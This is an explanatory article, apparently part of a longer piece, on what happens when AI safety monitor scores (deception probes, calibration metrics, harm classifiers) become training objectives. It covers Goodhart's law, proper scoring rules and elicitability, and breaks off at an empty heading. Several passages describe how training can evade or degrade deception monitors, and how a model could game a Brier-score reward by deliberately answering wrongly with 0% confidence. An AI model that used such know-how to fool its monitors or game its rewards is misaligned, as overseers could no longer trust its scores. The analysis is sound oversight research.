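# When a good safety measurement is turned into a training objective

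## From measuring a model to training on the measurement

Developers of large language models measure them for safety as well as skill. Many of these measurements are monitor scores, numbers that software computes from a model's outputs or internal activity and that people read as signs of honesty, calibration or harm. A developer can use a monitor score to decide whether to release a model or which of its answers to block. The developer can also train the model to improve the score, which is tempting because monitor scores cost much less per answer than expert review. But training on the score changes what it is evidence of. A low deception score is some reason to trust a model that was never trained to lower that score, but after such training it may reflect either honesty or just the training.

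### An honesty probe, a calibration metric and a harm classifier

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each token every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns those activations into a score, usually between 0 and 1, for some property such as deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a common method to train one. They gave a model the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted to a number between 0 and 1, to predict from the activations which instruction the model had been given. They cut off the last five tokens of each sentence so that the probe had to detect the intent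 to deceive rather than react to a false statement.

To validate a probe, researchers run it on outputs already labelled good or bad and choose a threshold score above which it flags an output. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad outputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good outputs it flags. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad output scores above a random good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

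A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, for instance with a corrupted attachment or a notice from someone in authority. An AI judge compared what each agent told the user with the log of what it had done. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model and trained probes on its activations. On 37 transcripts with outright false claims and 295 without, the probe for such claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 19% of the bad transcripts. At 2% it caught 57%, and at 5% it caught all of them. A high AUROC on one kind of deception is also weak evidence that a probe will detect another kind.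 The default probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested scored 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374, which is worse than chance, on another.

A calibration metric compares a model's stated probabilities with the outcomes. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. Its mean stated probability was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 of the 87 conjectures that survived an audit (10.3%), with proofs checked in the program Lean.

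The usual summary of such a gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). Claims are binned by stated probability, and the ECE is the average distance between each bin's mean stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by bin size. In the lowest bin of the conjecture study, 42 problems had a mean stated probability of 52.5%, and the model settled 4.8% of them. In the bin for the eighties, eight problems had a mean of 82.5%, and the model settled 37.5% of them. The ECE over all five bins was 0.513. The AUROC for distinguishing settled problems from unsettled ones was 0.714, so the model did tend to state higher probabilities for the problems it settled.

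Outcomes validate this measurement, so there have to be enough of them. With nine successes, the frequencies are rough, and the top bin held a single problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

A harm classifier estimates the probability that a text is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It scores the user's request together with the model's answer while the answer is being generated, and the system refuses if the score passes a threshold. A probe that uses little compute screens all traffic, and suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that uses more.

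In Anthropic's validation, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate cannot be much higher. The detection rate for attacks is harder to measure, because attackers keep inventing new ones and no fixed list of bad outputs covers them. Testers therefore spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break through. None found a method that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Google has also put activation probes into production, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

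### How a score enters training

A model under training is a policy, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y given a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes outputs with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. This doesn't require showing the policy a correct answer. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairwise comparisons to predict which of two outputs a judge would prefer.

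Developers usually add a brake, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler). It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, typically a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The quantity to maximize becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)],

where r is the reward, β sets the price of moving, and both averages run over outputs that the policy itself writes. The KL term is zero while the two models agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour outputs that the reference model would seldom write. If researchers validated a monitor on outputs like the reference model's, the penalty also keeps the policy near the region where that validation applies.

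Training is on-policy when the model learns from outputs it generates during training, and off-policy when it learns from a fixed set of outputs made beforehand. The difference matters for monitors because a fixed set contains a limited number of outputs that the monitor scores wrongly. On-policy training keeps producing new ones, and whenever the monitor scores one too highly, training makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs.

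Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, use both kinds in one pipeline. They start with a fixed set of prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and run a probe over the answers. A simulated careful labeller judges whatever the probe flags, and a simulated cheap labeller, who falls for plausible lies, judges the rest. Lies that the probe misses beat the truth in about 73% of comparisons, compared with about 12% for lies it catches. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and the policy then trains on-policy against the reward model, with the KL divergence held near 0.15. The probe's misses therefore lead to rewards for lying, through the labels and then the reward model. A developer could also subtract the probe's score from the reward directly, and experimenters have tried both approaches.

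### Goodhart's law

Central banks ran into a version of this problem fifty years ago. In the early 1970s they began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the chosen measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart drew a general lesson from this in a paper for a conference in Sydney that July, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version that most people now quote,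 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
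- Causal: whoever is in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, acts on the measure for its own ends.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example of causal Goodhart. Suppose long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are longer. A policy trained to maximize length will then write longer answers that are no better.

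The damage from optimizing a measurement depends on how its errors are distributed. In the regressional case, if the goal and the noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread, an output that measures 4 has an expected true value of 2. A higher measurement still means a better output on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this relationship depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, then among the very highest measurements, a higher number goes with a worse result. A detector that is slightly off everywhere may therefore hold up better under optimization than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

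### Three tests of whether a score keeps its meaning

"Ceases to be a good measure" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

One question, about incentives, is whether the behaviour that scores best is the behaviour the developer wanted. A policy that refuses every request would score very well on a harm classifier, and making the classifier more accurate would not change that. Strictly proper scoring rules pass this incentive test by design, but only for one narrow kind of behaviour, the reporting of probabilities.

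The separation test checks whether the score still separates bad outputs from good ones after training. Researchers can run it by computing the AUROC on fresh, labelled outputs of the trained policy. A probe with an AUROC well below 0.5 can still rank outputs by something related to truth, but in reverse order. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that the data used to fit such a probe cannot determine what its score means.

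The probability test is the strictest about numbers, because it requires a score of, say, 0.8 to stand for the same probability as before. Even before anyone trains on a score, it can be much better at separating cases than at estimating probabilities. ChatGPT's confidence ranked its conjectures fairly well, but the probabilities were very inaccurate. A score can even fail the probability test because training went well. Suppose a detector flags 80% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones. When one output in ten is bad, about 90% of flagged outputs are bad. If training cuts bad outputs to one in a thousand and the detector works exactly as before, only about 7% of flagged outputs are bad.

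Two terms describe what training can do to a monitor with an alarm threshold. The monitor is *evaded* when its old threshold no longer catches the bad outputs of the trained policy. It is *degraded* when it separates bad outputs from good ones less well than it did before training. An invented example with five good and five bad outputs and a threshold of 0.65 shows the difference:

| | Scores of good outputs | Scores of bad outputs | Bad outputs caught | AUROC |
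|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.84, 0.90, 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 0.96 |
| After training, all scores halved | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 | 0 of 5 | 0.96 |
| After training, only bad outputs' scores halved | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 | 0 of 5 | 0.68 |

When all scores halve, the monitor is evaded but not degraded. It misses every bad output at the old threshold, but it still scores the bad output higher in 24 of the 25 pairs of a bad and a good output. A new threshold of 0.325 again catches four of the five bad outputs with no false alarms. But finding that threshold requires labelled outputs from the trained policy, and a developer who looks only at the alarm count will wrongly think the model has stopped misbehaving. When only the bad outputs' scores halve, the monitor is both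 evaded and degraded, because any threshold that catches four bad outputs now also flags two of the five good ones.

### Forecaster and author

One way to score a model is to treat it as a forecaster and compare the probability it states with the outcome. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Each model picked an answer and stated a probability p that the answer was right. Its score was the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. This is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who wrote about how to verify forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950.

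When the model acts as an author, it produces an output and a monitor scores that output directly. No later outcome corrects the monitor's mistakes. If a probe gives a lie the same low deception score as the truth, training on that score rewards both equally.

Statisticians developed the theory of truthful scoring for forecasters. In its basic form, it assumes that the forecaster has a belief to report, that the report does not affect the outcome, and that the scorer sees the outcome. These assumptions may not hold for an author, and much training mixes the two roles. Even a ConfidenceBench question does, because the model chooses an answer as an author and assigns it a probability as a forecaster. Once it has chosen an answer, an honest probability gives the best expected score. But it could also choose an answer it knows is wrong, assign it 0%, and receive a perfect score. ffrench-Constant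 and colleagues report accuracy alongside the Brier score, which would reveal this strategy, and they were measuring models rather than training them. A developer who used the Brier score as the whole reward would reward the model for deliberately choosing wrong answers and assigning them 0%.

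## Proper scoring rules: when the truth scores best

A scoring rule is a function S(q, y) that turns a reported probability q and an outcome y into a number. Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower number is better. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability p, but reports q, expects a score of

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected score than q = p, whatever p is. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to 1952, and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

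### Which scores make honesty the best report

Under the Brier score, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the only minimum is at q = p. Multiplying out the squares shows that the expected score equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, but reporting q instead of p adds a penalty of (q − p)².

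The log score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected value, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), has the derivative (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), so it is also lowest only at q = p. Reporting q instead of p raises the expected score by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the same KL divergence that appears in the KL penalty. Developers use the log score, called cross-entropy loss, when they first train a language model to predict the next token.

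Absolute error, |y − q|, is not a proper scoring rule, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For p = 0.7 that is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises, so the best report is 1 rather than 0.7. The table gives the expected scores for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7. Its last column is the zero-one score, which is 1 when the report and the outcome are on opposite sides of 0.5.

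| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Levinstein (2017) gives a starker example in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while a person who absurdly gives every colour a probability of 0 has a total of only 1.

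The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, since reports of 0.6, 0.7 and 1 all score equally well. Its average over many cases is the ordinary error rate. Rewarding a model for a low error rate therefore gives it no reason to lie about which outcome is more likely, but also no reason to report an honest probability. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that almost any score can be made proper. The scorer works out which report would be best for each belief, then scores the forecaster as if they had made that report. Honesty is then optimal because the scorer already makes any exaggeration that would have helped the forecaster. Applying this method to absolute error produces the zero-one score, so the result can still be nearly useless for learning someone's probability, which requires a strictly proper score.

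### A convex curve and its tangents

All proper scores have the same geometry, which is easiest to see after flipping the sign so that the score becomes a reward R. On a graph of expected reward against the belief p, each report q gives a straight line, because p · R(q, 1) + (1 − p) · R(q, 0) is linear in p. The highest line at each p gives the best available expected reward for that belief. These highest points form a curve, G, which is convex (it bends upward like a bowl) because the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

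If the score is proper, the line for report q has to reach the edge at p = q, since that report is optimal for someone who believes q. It never rises above the edge, so it is a tangent. The rewards are then the heights of the tangent at the two ends of the graph:

R(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q), and R(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

Conversely, any strictly convex G gives a strictly proper score through these formulas, because a tangent to such a curve touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else. So there are infinitely many strictly proper scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits John McCarthy with the first general characterization, for finitely many outcomes, in 1956. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a version for general probability distributions.

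For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a convex curve that is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and −0.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 the curve is at −0.09 and its slope is 0.8, so the tangent there passes through −0.25 at p = 0.7, where the curve is at −0.21. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 therefore has an expected score 0.04 lower than if they had reported 0.7, and this loss equals (0.9 − 0.7)².

For absolute error, all the lines cross where p is 0.5 and the reward is −0.5. The lines for reports of 0 and 1 are the steepest, and their upper halves form a V. The line for 0.7 lies below the V everywhere except at the crossing, so someone who believes 0.7 shouldn't report it.

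### Scores as averages over decisions

People usually want a probability in order to decide something. For example, a developer might block an answer when its probability of harm is above a threshold c. If the penalty is c for blocking a harmless answer and 1 − c for letting through a harmful one, blocking has the lower expected penalty exactly when the probability of harm is above c.

Suppose the developer relies on a reported probability q without knowing which threshold c will apply. If the answer is harmful, the developer loses 1 − c for each threshold above q. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this loss is (1 − q)²/2. If the answer is harmless, the developer loses c for each threshold below q, which averages to q²/2. Doubling these averages gives the Brier score.

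Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score is an average of this kind with some weighting of the thresholds. The log score has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 50%. The zero-one score puts all its weight on 50%. A score is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight. Reporting 0.9 when you believe 0.7 then always worsens the expected score, because it leads to the wrong choice whenever the threshold lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

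Levinstein concludes that the right score for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. For example, if a developer will block answers that a harm classifier gives at least a 1% probability of harm, errors near 1% matter a great deal, but the Brier score gives them little weight.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score mixes several things together, and Murphy published a way of separating them in 1973. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let n_k be the number of forecasts in group k, f_k the stated probability, o_k the frequency with which the event happened, and ō the frequency over all N forecasts. Then

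Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is resolution, which is subtracted because it is good for outcomes to differ between groups. The third is the uncertainty of the events, which doesn't depend on the forecaster.

Suppose a model gives five claims a probability of 80%, and three of them are true. It gives five other claims 20%, and one of them is true. In the 80% group, the squared error is 0.04 for each true claim and 0.64 for each false one, a total of 1.40. In the 20% group, it is 0.64 for the true claim and 0.04 for each false one, a total of 0.80. The Brier score is the average over all ten claims, 2.20/10 = 0.22.

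The model's probabilities are off by 0.2 on half of the claims and match the observed frequency on the other half, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Overall, 40% of the claims are true, and each group's frequency (60% and 20%) differs from that by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The three terms combine to 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, which matches the Brier score.

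| Forecasts for the same ten claims | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five, 20% for five | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 60% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 40% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% for the true claims, 0% for the false | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

A forecaster who gives all ten claims 40% is perfectly calibrated but has the worst Brier score of the four, because the forecasts don't help anyone tell true claims from false ones. A strictly proper score rewards both calibration and resolution, with a fixed trade-off between them. Similar decompositions exist for other proper scores, and Gruber's *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) extends them beyond classification.

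### What the guarantee rests on

With a strictly proper score, the measurement and the training objective can be the same function. The expected Brier score is (q − p)², where q is the reported probability and p is the true one, plus a term that the report can't change. So any fall in the expected score means that the reports have moved closer to the true probabilities on average, no matter how hard the score is optimized. Training on a harm classifier gives no such assurance, because it also rewards harmful outputs that the classifier misses. A model can still memorize the outcomes in a small training set, but its Brier score on fresh outcomes will show that.

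This is the most favourable case for training on a measurement, and it rests on several conditions:

- The quantity of interest has a proper score. Probabilities and means do, but variance, for example, does not.
- The forecaster neither chooses nor influences the event. A model that deliberately picks a wrong answer and gives it 0% breaks this condition.
- The forecaster earns nothing else that depends on the report, such as approval for sounding sure.
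- The scorer sees the true outcome, and not just a judge's opinion of it.
- Training can reach the best report.

The proofs also assume that the forecaster tries to maximize the expected score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites a calculation by Murphy and Winkler for a cautious forecaster, to whom each extra point is worth less than the one before. When this forecaster believed an event had a probability of 0.9, the best report under a quadratic score was about 0.64. Bickel's own calculations mostly gave much smaller distortions. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it satisfies the assumption unless the developer caps or reshapes the score.

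Weather forecasters often use skill scores, which divide a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this normalization generally makes the score improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, however, Murphy showed that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

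### When the model cannot reach the truth

Real models usually don't meet the last condition on the list. A model may be too small to represent the true probabilities, or training may stop early. Every strictly proper score still ranks the perfect forecast first, but different scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as Hu and Kash (2025) stress in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*.

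Suppose a harm classifier receives two equally common kinds of input, one harmful 1% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Version A reports 0.1% and 50%, while version B reports 1% and 55%. Compared with reporting the true probabilities, A adds about 0.00004 to the expected Brier score and B adds 0.00125, so A does better, since lower is better. On the log score, A adds 0.0070 and B adds 0.0025, so B does better. If training could reach only these two versions, the choice of score would determine which one the developer got. Version A understates the rarer harm tenfold, so a system that blocked inputs rated 0.5% or higher would let all inputs of that kind through.

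Hu and Kash study a version of this problem in which the developer wants to estimate variance. Variance has no proper score, but it equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and both means have proper scores. The developer can therefore use a weighted sum of the two scores. If the model family contains the true distribution, the weights make no difference. But suppose the data have a mean of 2 and a variance of 5, and the developer fits a Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean. With all the weight on the mean, the estimated variance is 2. With squared error and all the weight on the mean of the squares, it is about 2.54, which is closer but still poor. In Hu and Kash's simulations, the estimate moved steadily in one direction as a weight increased, and the best choice was often to set one of the weights to zero.

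With more than two possible outcomes, different proper scores can also rank the same forecasters differently on a single question. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the first is correct. One forecaster gives the answers 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gives them 48%, 26% and 26%. The log score depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so the first forecaster does better. The second does better on the Brier score, where lower is better. Summed over all three answers, it is 0.50 for the first forecaster and about 0.41 for the second, because the first put so much probability on a single wrong answer.

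The choice of scoring rule may matter little for comparing forecasters. Bickel examined five years of multiple-choice exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers. The students' rankings by total score under the quadratic and log rules had a correlation of 0.991. This result is less reassuring about training, which selects the model with the best score and can settle on one that ranks differently under the two rules.

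Optimizing a proper score does not guarantee calibration when a model cannot represent the true probabilities, though many people assume it does. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, claimed that logistic regression is calibrated because it directly optimizes the log score. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Half the cases have the label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and the other half have the label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it cannot match these steps. It could report 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but a sloping curve has a better log score, and the curve with the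 best score is badly miscalibrated.

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction based only on its stated probabilities would improve its expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule. Such a correction replaces one stated probability with another, for example by changing every 80% to 60%. If the model's 80% claims come true 60% of the time, this change improves its expected score.

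Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only gentle corrections, in which the adjustments to two stated probabilities differ by no more than the probabilities themselves do. The most that such a correction can take off the expected Brier score is the post-processing gap. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, the largest average value of (y − f)η(f), where f is the stated probability and η is any function between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than its input. The two are tied together by

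(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

If the ten claims above were the whole population, the best correction would be to change 80% to 60%, which gives a gap of 0.02. The smooth calibration error would be 0.1, so the gap would fall between its bounds of 0.01 and 0.2. A similar result holds for the log score, with the corrections applied to the log-odds instead of the probabilities.

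This suggests why large neural networks are often calibrated although nobody trained them for it. A few extra layers could carry out a gentle correction, so a well-trained network should gain little from one. The argument doesn't apply to logistic regression, which has no room for extra layers. It also fails for older image classifiers, which fitted small training sets so closely that what was optimal on the training data was not optimal on new data. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is heuristic for neural networks, and their theorems cover only yes-or-no outcomes. *L_2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the same gap to prove a guarantee for training with a standard penalty on large weights.

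They also prove a guarantee for training that minimizes the Brier score plus a penalty for complexity. If the model family includes every gently corrected version of its members, and no correction raises the penalty by more than λ, the post-processing gap is at most λ and the smooth calibration error at most √λ. The same argument applies to other extra terms. For example, if the objective also rewards a model for sounding confident, and correcting its overconfidence would reduce that reward by up to 0.04, the post-processing gap could be as high as 0.04 and the smooth calibration error as high as 0.2, even though the objective still includes the proper score.

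## Elicitability: which quantities can be rewarded truthfully

Strictly proper scores reward truthful probabilities, but a developer may want some other number from a forecaster, such as the average harm a model will do or the harm it will do in the worst 1% of cases. Only some of these numbers have a score that makes the truth the best report. If a developer scores forecasts of any other number, the score will reward the forecaster for reporting something else.

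### Matching the score to the quantity

A scoring function S(x, y) is the penalty for reporting x when the outcome is y. It is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if reporting the true value of that quantity always gives the lowest expected penalty. It is strictly consistent if every other report does worse. A quantity is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) defines these properties relative to a set of distributions the outcome might follow, because a quantity can be elicitable for one set and not for a larger one.

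Squared error, (x − y)², elicits the mean. If the mean is μ, the expected penalty is (x − μ)² plus the variance, which doesn't depend on x. The Brier score is the special case where y is either 0 or 1, so the mean is the probability of a 1.

Absolute error, |x − y|, elicits the median. Raising x a little increases the penalty when the outcome y is below x and reduces it by the same amount when y is above, so the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the best x. This is why absolute error failed as a score for probabilities. When an event has a 70% chance, the median of its 0-or-1 outcome is 1, so the best report is 1 instead of 0.7.

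The pinball loss elicits any other quantile. For the α-quantile, it charges 1 − α for each unit by which the report is too high and α for each unit by which it is too low. If F(x) is the probability of an outcome at or below x, raising x changes the expected penalty at the rate

(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α,

which is zero where F(x) = α. For the 99th percentile, a report that is too low costs 99 times as much per unit as one that is too high.

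Suppose a developer wants a 90% range defined by two quantiles, a and b, with a 5% chance that the outcome falls below a and a 5% chance that it falls above b. The usual interval score is a penalty equal to the width b − a plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses the range, and it is strictly consistent for this pair of quantiles. But Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score elicits the shortest range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome, at least for the kinds of distributions that forecasters meet in practice.

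*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that it is a mistake to ask for "a good estimate" without saying which quantity or which score. Ziegel's *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) points to a simulation in that paper where the wrong score ranked skilful forecasts below ones that predicted no change.

An elicitable quantity usually has many suitable scores. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, shows that −f(x) − f′(x)(y − x) elicits the mean for any strictly convex f. This applies the same tangent construction used for proper scores to outcomes that can be any number.

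### Why no score elicits the variance

An argument from Osband's doctoral thesis of 1985 rules out many quantities in a few lines. Suppose S is strictly consistent for some quantity, and two distributions, F₀ and F₁, both have the value t. Mix them by drawing the outcome from F₁ with probability λ and from F₀ otherwise. Under the mixture, the expected penalty for a report x is

λ · E₁[S(x, Y)] + (1 − λ) · E₀[S(x, Y)],

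where E₁ and E₀ are expectations under the two distributions. Both expectations are lowest at x = t and nowhere else, so their weighted sum is too. The mixture must therefore also have the value t.

Variance fails this condition. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does one that is certain to be 2. If a fair coin decides between them, the variance is 1. So no score elicits the variance alone.

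Asking for the mean as well as the variance helps, but only with the right score. For example, a penalty of (v − (y − m)²)², where m is the reported mean, v the reported variance and y the outcome, can reward a false report. Suppose the outcome is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 9. The truthful report has an expected penalty of 576. Reporting a mean of 5 and a variance of 25 always gives a penalty of 0, because both possible outcomes are 5 away from the reported mean, and 5² is 25.

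One can instead score the mean and the mean of the squares, as Hu and Kash did, and compute the variance from them. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) uses this pair as its simplest example of joint elicitation.

Another way around the obstacle is to score each report against two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂. The expected value of (y₁ − y₂)²/2 is the variance, so scoring a report by its squared error against (y₁ − y₂)²/2 elicits the variance alone. Frongillo and Kash (2015) warn in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* that such scores need much more information. A weather forecaster sees only one outcome for each day, but an AI developer can often run a model twice on the same prompt or compare two randomly chosen users.

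### Reporting several numbers together

Elicitation complexity measures how far a quantity is from being elicitable. It is the smallest number of values a forecaster must report so that a score can elicit them together and the developer can compute the quantity from them. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the measure, and Frongillo and Kash generalized it. The variance has complexity 2, and a list of k different percentiles has complexity k. If there are only n possible outcomes, no quantity has complexity above n − 1, because n − 1 probabilities describe the whole distribution.

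The definition needs a restriction because the digits of a single real number can encode an entire distribution. Frongillo and Kash therefore count only reports that satisfy a regularity condition, which requires an equation about an expected value to determine the report, as E[Y − x] = 0 determines the mean.

They also prove a general result about pairs. Take any loss L(a, y) for making a choice a when the outcome is y. The lowest expected loss that anyone can achieve is usually not elicitable, but it becomes so together with the choice that achieves it. The forecaster reports a choice a and its expected loss r, and pays

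H(r) + h(r)(L(a, y) − r),

where h is any positive, strictly decreasing function and H is its integral. For a given choice, the best r is that choice's true expected loss. The expected penalty is then H of that loss, which rises with the loss, so the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. The variance fits this pattern, because it is the lowest achievable expected squared error and the mean achieves it.

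The same result closes the loophole in confidence tests, where a model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and assigning it a 0% chance of being right. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let h(r) = 2(1 − r). The formula becomes the Brier score plus a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability c of being right and the model reports c, the expected total penalty is 1 − c². That is 0.36 when c is 0.8, compared with 1 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0%. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

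Banks have long faced this problem. Their most common measure of risk, value at risk, is a quantile of the possible losses, so it is elicitable, but it doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond that quantile are. Expected shortfall does, because it is the mean of a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Ziegel notes that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was considering a switch to it in 2012.

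Expected shortfall fails Osband's condition. Suppose one AI model does 10 units of harm to every user, and another does 20 units to one user in 200 and none to the rest. The expected shortfall, here the mean harm among the worst-off 1% of users, is 10 for both models. If half the users get each model, it is 12.5.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the expected shortfall is elicitable jointly with the quantile where the tail begins, as long as that quantile is unique. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that such pairs were generally impossible unless, like the mean and variance, they were a relabelling of quantities that are each elicitable. With high outcomes as the bad ones, and a positive shortfall, one suitable penalty for reporting a 99th percentile q and a mean e for the worst 1% is

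ln e + (q + 100 · max(y − q, 0))/e.

The bracket's expected value is lowest when q is the true 99th percentile, and that lowest value is the expected shortfall. So this is another case of eliciting a lowest expected loss together with the choice that achieves it.

### An invented example: forecasting harm to users

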